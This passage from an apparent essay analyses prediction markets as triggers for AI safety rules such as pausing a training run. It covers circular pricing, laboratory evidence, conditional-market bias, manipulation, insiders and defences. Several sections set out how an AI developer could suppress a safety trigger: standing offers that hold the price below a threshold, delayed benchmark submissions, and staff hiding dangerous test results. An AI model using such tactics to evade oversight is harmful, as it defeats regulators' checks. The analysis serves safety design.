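Later work weakened this result. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, found that continuous trading largely rules out multiple prices when conversion hurts shareholders, and Pennacchi and Tchistyi identified an error in Sundaresan and Wang's proof. Suppose conversion creates three new shares, and traders don't expect it until the bank's assets fall to $95, when a share would be worth $5. Conversion would immediately reduce the share's value to $3.75. Traders who foresee that loss sell earlier, which triggers conversion earlier. This repeats until conversion happens at $100, where a share is worth $5 afterwards and nobody faces a sudden loss.

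Berg and Schliephake answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether these papers solved the problem, because trading often stops in a crisis, when conversion matters most. Their own model can produce a single price even without continuous trading if traders have fairly precise private information and conversion doesn't create too many shares.

These replies help less with a safety trigger. Acting on a disaster contract's price moves that price back across the trigger, just as conversion into one new share moves the share price back. Glasserman and Nouri agree with Sundaresan and Wang that no price may exist in that case. Pennacchi and Tchistyi show that the problem largely disappears for bonds that never mature, because the lump-sum repayment at maturity causes most of it. But an event contract pays everything on its final date.

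### What happened in the laboratory

No bank had issued a CoCo with a market trigger, so Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested the idea on 424 students in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. In the fixed-trigger sessions, a median price below $5 triggered a conversion that raised the asset's value by $2 in some rounds and lowered it by $2 in others.

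When conversion raised the asset's value, no price was consistent in theory for underlying values from $3 up to $5. At values between $4.40 and $4.99, the trigger wrongly failed to operate 58% of the time. Between $3.00 and $4.39, the rule mostly produced the right decision, even though prices missed the asset's final value by 86 cents more than in rounds without conversion. Traders had a reason to keep the price below $5, because conversion made their assets more valuable.

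When conversion lowered the value, the trigger wrongly operated 67% of the time at underlying values between $5.00 and $5.59. Traders who expected a conversion sold the asset for less, and the low price then caused the conversion.

In other sessions, students acting as regulators saw the price and earned money for correct decisions. Their decisions were wrong over a wider range of values than decisions under the fixed trigger. Davis and colleagues then added a market on whether the regulator would convert. In Bond and colleagues' theory, such a market solves the problem. Prices became somewhat more accurate, but the number of wrong decisions hardly fell.

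*Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion* (2017) reports a second experiment, in which some regulators had information of their own. Each regulator had a 50% chance of seeing the true value, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018). Traders tended to assume that regulators always knew it, so prices misled the regulators who didn't. When conversion raised the value, these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and the fixed trigger did better overall. Regulators did better when conversion lowered the value.

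A precaution against disaster pushes the price back across the trigger, like the conversion that raised the asset's value. The experiments therefore favour a fixed trigger for safety rules, which conflicts with the theory that a regulator's own information helps. But the regulator in the experiments had perfect information half the time, whereas a real one would usually have some information all the time. Most of the students' errors also occurred near $5, where the right decision was a close call. In a safety rule, confusing a 2% risk with a 20% risk could be disastrous.

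### Separate contracts for acting and not acting

Conditional contracts avoid the circular price. One contract pays $1 if the disaster happens after the regulator acts, and the exchange cancels all trades in it if the regulator doesn't act. A second contract works the same way for inaction. In the opening example they would trade at 2 cents and 20 cents at the same time, and the difference would show that acting reduces the risk by 18 percentage points.

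The difference can be badly misleading if the regulator knows something that traders don't. Suppose a situation is equally likely to be calm or alarming, and only the regulator can find out which, through confidential tests. Acting halves the risk in either case, and the regulator acts in 90% of alarming situations and 10% of calm ones.

| | If the regulator acts | If the regulator doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
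| Risk in a calm situation | 0.5% | 1% |
| Risk in an alarming situation | 10% | 20% |
| Average risk if the regulator always did the same | 5.25% | 10.5% |
| Price of the conditional contract | 9.05 cents | 2.9 cents |

The contract on acting costs more because the regulator acts mainly when things look bad (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 9.05%). Each price is the correct probability given the regulator's choice, but someone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the precaution triples the risk. Hospital patients are similarly more likely to die than people at home, even if hospitals save lives.

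The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued for basing policy on conditional markets, replies that this bias arises only if the decision uses information that isn't yet in the price. Officials could publish what they know, or trade on it, before the final prices are set. They could also announce exactly when they will decide, so that traders know which prices count.

In 2025 the blogger Dynomight restarted the debate by arguing that conditional markets don't measure the effect of a decision even when the decision depends only on market prices. For example, suppose precaution A leaves a 6% risk, while B leaves either 1% or 13% with equal probability, an average of 7%. A public test will reveal B's risk, and the regulator will then choose the precaution with the cheaper contract. Trades on B will stand only if the test shows a 1% risk, so B's contract costs 1 cent today. A regulator who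 relied on today's prices would choose B immediately and accept a 7% risk instead of 6%.

Hanson's point about timing solves the problem in this example, because after the test the contract on B would cost either 1 cent or 13 cents, and either price would be right. It doesn't solve the problem when the regulator has to keep evidence secret. For that situation, Hanson suggests deciding a small share of cases at random. If a coin toss settled 5% of decisions and the contracts counted only in those cases, the table would show the correct prices of 5.25 and 10.5 cents.

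Randomising can do serious harm when the decision concerns a catastrophe. In about one alarming situation in 80, the coin flip would rule out the precaution, leaving a 20% risk instead of 10%. Traders would also have little reason to do research, because each contract would count only 2.5% of the time, and correcting a 3-cent error would earn less than a tenth of a cent per contract on average. Randomising seems more suitable for small, frequent decisions, such as which models to inspect first, than for deciding whether to pause a dangerous training run.

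### Who would push the price

A rule gives people a reason to influence the price even if they lose money on the trades. An AI developer may want to avoid a pause, while its competitors may want to cause one. A trader who holds No contracts also benefits from the precaution, because cutting the risk from 20% to 2% makes each contract worth 18 cents more. A trader with 100,000 of them would gain $18,000, while in the thin order book described earlier, less than $100 was enough to move the last trade price to 12 cents.

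The main argument against worrying about manipulation comes from Hanson and Oprea (2009). In their model, as Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) summarise it in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a manipulator's orders increase the profit from informed trading and can make prices more accurate. If a campaigner pushes the price of a 2% risk up to 10 cents, a trader who knows the true risk can sell at 10 cents and expect to gain 8 cents per contract. The more often people try this, the more money others can make by studying the risk.

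But the rule can remove that reward when the manipulator wants the price to stay low. Suppose the underlying risk is 20%, and a pause would cost a developer $200 million. The developer offers five million Yes contracts at 9 cents, which requires $4.55 million of collateral. Informed traders could buy them all for $450,000 and would expect a profit of $550,000 if nothing else changed. But once they have bought them all, the price can rise to 10 cents, and the regulator orders the pause. Each contract is then worth 2 cents, so the traders expect to lose $350,000 because their buying revealed the danger.

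Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore holds better for false alarms than for suppressed ones. A contract that counted only if the regulator did nothing would refund buyers if the regulator acted. They wouldn't lose money, but they wouldn't earn any either, so somebody would have to pay them separately for the information.

Even without such a rule, the evidence on price manipulation is mixed. Davis and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which manipulators struggled to move prices the way they wanted, although prices often failed to reflect the underlying value anyway. Dai and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rhode and Strumpf, which found that documented attempts in real markets had only brief effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger field test, making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects on prices faded but were still visible after 60 days. They were smaller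 in markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probability estimates.

Manifold's traders had only play money to gain from correcting a price, so a real-money market might recover faster. But if a single trade at 10 cents triggers a safety rule, the regulator has to act even if the price is back at 3 cents a minute later. For an unprecedented disaster, traders also have few outside probability estimates to help them recognise a false price.

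### Moving the number that settles the contract

A manipulator can also change the figure that decides the payout rather than the contract's price. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract, launched in February 2026, on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Someone who held Yes could buy Bitcoin just before the deadline to push its price above the starting level.

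After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each deadline. The increase was largest when the two outcomes were about equally likely, and part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the traders weren't responding to news. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the deadline lost 1% of the time in periods without unusual trading, but 34% of the time when a large last-minute push went against it.

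Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million in profits over two months to 821 accounts. They identified these accounts by their gains in periods with unusual trading, so some of the traders may just have been lucky.

A safety rule based on an obscure index would probably be easier to influence than one based on the price of Bitcoin, which is one of the most heavily traded assets in the world. If someone intended to move a GPU rental index at settlement, the price of a contract on that index could accurately predict the index and still mislead a regulator. A developer could also influence a contract on a benchmark by delaying a submission, without changing what its best model can do.

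### Insiders

Employees of AI companies may know test results that would make a public price much more accurate. Letting them trade would also reduce the bias in conditional contracts. But other traders would lose money to them, and market makers would post smaller offers. Letting employees trade could also give them a reason to hide a dangerous result until they had finished buying.

People who know what the regulator will do create a different problem. Suppose the disaster contract trades at 12 cents and an official knows the precaution is coming. The official can sell Yes at 12 cents, because it will soon be worth 2 cents. If enough people do the same, the price falls below 10 cents and the rule no longer requires the precaution. The sellers had correct information, but their trades prevented the precaution they were counting on.

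Banning both groups from trading removes these incentives but makes the price less informative. Employees could instead report test results directly to the regulator, giving it the kind of independent evidence that Bond and colleagues found necessary. Internal markets, which Abaluck suggests, would also collect what employees know without outsiders having to trade against them.

### What the defences cost

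Averaging the price over time makes a brief push much less effective. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the Bitcoin contract on an average price. The average soon covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, Dai and colleagues' method identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in periods with unusual trading. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Their profits would likely have fallen somewhat anyway, because the method had selected accounts with unusually good results. But the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared as well, which is stronger evidence that averaging worked.

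Averaging prices delays a safety rule's response to real danger. The table shows how long the average price of a contract that had been trading at 4 cents would take to reach 10 cents after a sudden and lasting rise.

| New price | With a 24-hour average | With a 7-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 18 hours | 5.3 days |
| 30 cents | 5.5 hours | 1.6 days |
| 90 cents | 1.7 hours | 12 hours |

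If a rule responds only after a price change has lasted for a set time, a manipulator would have to hold the price at the new level for that long, while other traders had time to sell. Nechepurenko describes two examples from the 2024 election. The price of a Trump victory on Polymarket rose by about 11 cents after the June debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its earlier level. It rose by a similar amount after the July assassination attempt and was still at the higher level four hours later. A rule that required a 10-cent rise to last four hours would have ignored the first jump and responded to the second.

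A one-day delay matters little for a training run that lasts months, but it could be too long for a cyberattack already under way. Averaging also doesn't stop the developer in the earlier example from using a standing offer to hold the price at 9 cents for weeks.

A minimum-depth rule would ignore prices that someone could move with a small trade. For example, the trigger might count only if it would take at least $100,000 to move the price by 2 cents. This makes it more expensive to cause a false alarm. But market makers tend to withdraw when they fear that others know more, which may be when the danger is greatest. A developer's large offer at 9 cents would also help the market pass the depth test. If the market becomes too thin, the rule should require a review instead of treating the missing price as a sign of safety.

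Combining several sources reduces dependence on any one of them. Suppose a market, an expert panel and a set of model tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time and miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring two of the three to agree reduces false alarms to 0.7% and misses to 10.4%. Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but misses 49% of real dangers. The two-out-of-three rule also makes the regulator wait for a second source, which could take weeks if that source is a laboratory trial. The benefit shrinks if the panel bases its estimate on the market price, and two exchanges whose traders copy each other provide little more information than one.

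Using the price to trigger a review can also make the price consistent again. Suppose the underlying risk is 20%, the precaution cuts it to 2%, and a price of 10 cents starts a review that has a 50% chance of leading to the precaution. The contract is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 cents, which is high enough to start the review. But if the review leads to the precaution 90% of the time, the contract is worth only 3.8 cents, which is too low to start the review, and the circular problem returns. A review that reliably leads to the precaution therefore needs a trigger no higher than the price traders would pay if they expected the precaution. A trigger of 2 cents would work here, but in a thin market even a contract on an impossible event can trade above that, so the regulator would have to pay for many unnecessary reviews.
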